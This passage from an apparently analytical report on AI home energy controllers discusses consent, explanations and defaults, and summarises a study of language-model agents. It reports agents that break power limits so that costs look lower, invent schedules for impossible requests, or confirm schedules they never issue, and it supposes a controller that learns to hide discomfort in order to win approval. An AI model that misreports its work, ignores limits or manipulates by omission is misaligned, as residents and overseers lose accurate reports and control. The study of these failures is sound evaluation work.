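In the test described earlier, a generic explanation reduced acceptance of an unchanged plan. The same test also removed three other kinds of household information, one at a time.

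| Information behind the proposal | Simulated acceptance |
|---|---|
| Everything | 77.1% |
| No memory of earlier feedback | 65.7% |
| No calendar | 54.3% |
| No questionnaire about the household | 45.7% |
| Generic explanation | 37.1% |

The plan never changed, so comfort and cost cannot explain the 40-point fall in acceptance, from 77.1 to 37.1 per cent. The fall is as large as EnergyBridge's lead over HEMA in Tianjin, so better explanations alone could account for that lead, although the two programs' plans also differed. The sample was probably small, since the percentages correspond to 27 and 13 acceptances out of 35, the number of events in each city.

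A controller can tailor an explanation to a resident without manipulating them. If a resident needs hot water by 21:00, telling them that the tank will be ready at 20:00 gives them a good reason to accept the controller's plan. But a program trained on approval could learn to omit that the plan will leave the bedroom cold, and the acceptance rate wouldn't reveal the omission.

Another result suggests that acceptance rates alone may not show how residents will rate the outcome. In a one-day test without the consent step, simulated residents of four types scored what had happened. EnergyBridge came first for only one type, a comfort-minded person who stays at home. The rule-based scheduler, whose plans households mostly refused in the other test, came first for two. One day is too short to rank the methods, and EnergyBridge had the highest scores after events in the main test.

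The human role-players were not in the rooms they were judging. Real residents could be more cautious, or more willing if the payment were real. A better test would ask the same residents before the event whether they accept the plan, and afterwards whether they would accept it again. If personal explanations raised acceptance before the event but not afterwards, they would be persuading residents without making the plan suit the household better.

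Asking residents for consent is useful even when their consent is a poor measure of satisfaction, because they can refuse and stop the plan. This gives them some control whether or not the controller has estimated their comfort correctly.

### Language-model agents under conflicting demands

Consent also depends on the program doing what it said it would do. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as home energy agents that schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric car charger. The agents received requests in ordinary language and used half-hourly British electricity prices. The researchers compared the agents' schedules with the cheapest valid ones, which a conventional optimisation program calculated.

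On ordinary days the agents did well. Over one week of archived prices, schedules from three of the models cost between £24.63 and £25.00, compared with £24.10 for the best possible schedule and £51.27 for an overnight timer. The models differed much more in 13 scenarios where a cheap schedule conflicted with another requirement. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result under the basic instructions, then under instructions that put firm limits ahead of cost and told the agent to report impossible requests.

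| Model | All scenarios | Power limit | Impossible request | Request conflicts with calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 83% | 33% / 100% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | 100% / 100% | 17% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50% | 50% / 67% | 50% / 0% | 67% / 0% |

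GPT-4o-mini broke the power limit every time, although it had found the cheapest schedule in every ordinary test with the same type of interface. Ignoring the limit made its schedules look cheaper than the best valid ones. Qwen-3 invented schedules for 7 of its 12 impossible requests, and Llama-3.3 did so for 6 of its 12. Firmer instructions helped some models but made Llama-3.3 worse in several scenarios.

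In one scenario, the car had to be ready by 06:30 with no time to spare. Claude and Gemini both stated the deadline correctly, then started charging half an hour too late. A resident who approved the explanation would have approved something the charger didn't do. In another version of the test, where a program extracted commands from the model's free text, Claude often confirmed a schedule without issuing any command.

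Jonah and colleagues therefore recommend a separate program that checks every schedule against the deadlines and power limits before any appliance starts. This is sound advice for rules a program can check, but the check cannot establish what the resident meant. The resident's consent should apply to the schedule that passed.

In the calendar scenario, the resident asks for overnight charging, but the calendar shows a 05:30 departure that leaves too little time for it. The test counts following the calendar as correct. In a real home, the trip might have been cancelled, and the resident's request might be more recent than the calendar entry. Asking would take one message, while a wrong guess could leave someone with an uncharged car. The agents could commit a schedule or report that none was possible, but they had no tool for asking the resident which instruction still applied.

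The test did not model heating, cooling or comfort, and the requests came from researchers, not households. Newer models may also make fewer of these errors. The wider evidence is also at an early stage. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and judged none of the systems ready for industry to adopt. Only four studies had reached the pilot stage. The reviewers consider language models better suited to serve as an interface to conventional controllers than to replace them, and they class unvalidated simulations of occupants as research tools.

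### Tired and uninformed answers

The simplest objection to asking is that people get tired of it. If each question causes residents 20 cents' worth of annoyance, asking daily adds up to €73 a year. Fatigue can also make the answers less accurate. In the earlier example, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent reduces the value of an answer from 52 to 24 cents, and below 71 per cent the answer is worth nothing. A controller should therefore stop asking when the answers no longer affect its plans, and its designer should cap the number of questions in case it underestimates the annoyance.

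Residents may also lack the information they need to answer well. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026), 85 people played a homeowner and used GPT-4o to find five ways to cut a household's energy bill. Most wrote short prompts (the median was about 16 words) and relied heavily on the model's analysis. The paper also cites earlier work in which people who knew little about a subject tended to follow an AI program's explanations, right or wrong.

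People who rated their own knowledge of energy or AI highly behaved much like the others. Only one of 20 measures differed significantly between the groups, about as many as expected by chance. Jung and colleagues suggest that the language model may reduce the effect of differences in expertise. But a study with 85 people in four groups could easily miss moderate differences, and people who all rely on the same analysis can all repeat its errors.

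When a controller asks a resident to trade comfort for money, its estimate of the saving may be wrong. In tests by He and Jazizadeh on 120 queries, using data from four homes, a language-model home agent was accurate on 86 per cent of device-control tasks and 74 per cent of scheduling tasks, but only 49 per cent of cost estimates. If it asks "Would you accept 20 °C this evening to save €2?" and the real saving is 40 cents, a sincere "yes" will mislead it about how much the resident values comfort relative to money. A conventional program should calculate the saving, and the language model can then phrase the question.

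### Defaults that decide for people

Many residents will not answer, so the designer has to decide how the controller treats silence. In the example, a silent household has an expected score of €4.20 if plan C goes ahead unless somebody objects, and €3.00 if C needs explicit approval and A is the default. Since silence is weak evidence of contentment, requiring approval is usually better for the household. A company that earns money by reducing electricity use at peak times may prefer to go ahead unless somebody objects.

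The warmer default also harms some households. A household with a w of €0.10 loses €1.60 every evening it stays silent under plan A, or €48 over 30 evenings. This is a serious loss for a family short of money, and the temperature log won't show it because the house is always warm. A designer can reduce the harm by asking about the budget when the system is installed, and by showing on each bill what a cooler setting would have saved.

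The options a controller offers can influence residents as much as the default does. A resident who sees only A and C cannot ask for B, and one who has ten minutes to reply may accept the suggested option. EnergyBridge has a better design because it lets residents ask for changes as well as accept or refuse, although each revision takes more of their time.

Sometimes the answer will arrive after the controller has to start. Suppose it asks at 16:00, when electricity is cheap, and nobody replies until 17:00. It could begin plan A and switch to C if the resident turns out to have a low w. Even if the first hour of heating then wastes 60 cents, the average score is (2.00 + 3.00) / 2 = €2.50, still 50 cents better than never asking. Starting with C would be riskier, because missing an hour of cheap heating may leave too little time to warm the house before the residents return.

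The safety rules described earlier should not wait for a reply. The controller should turn on the heat first and tell the residents afterwards.
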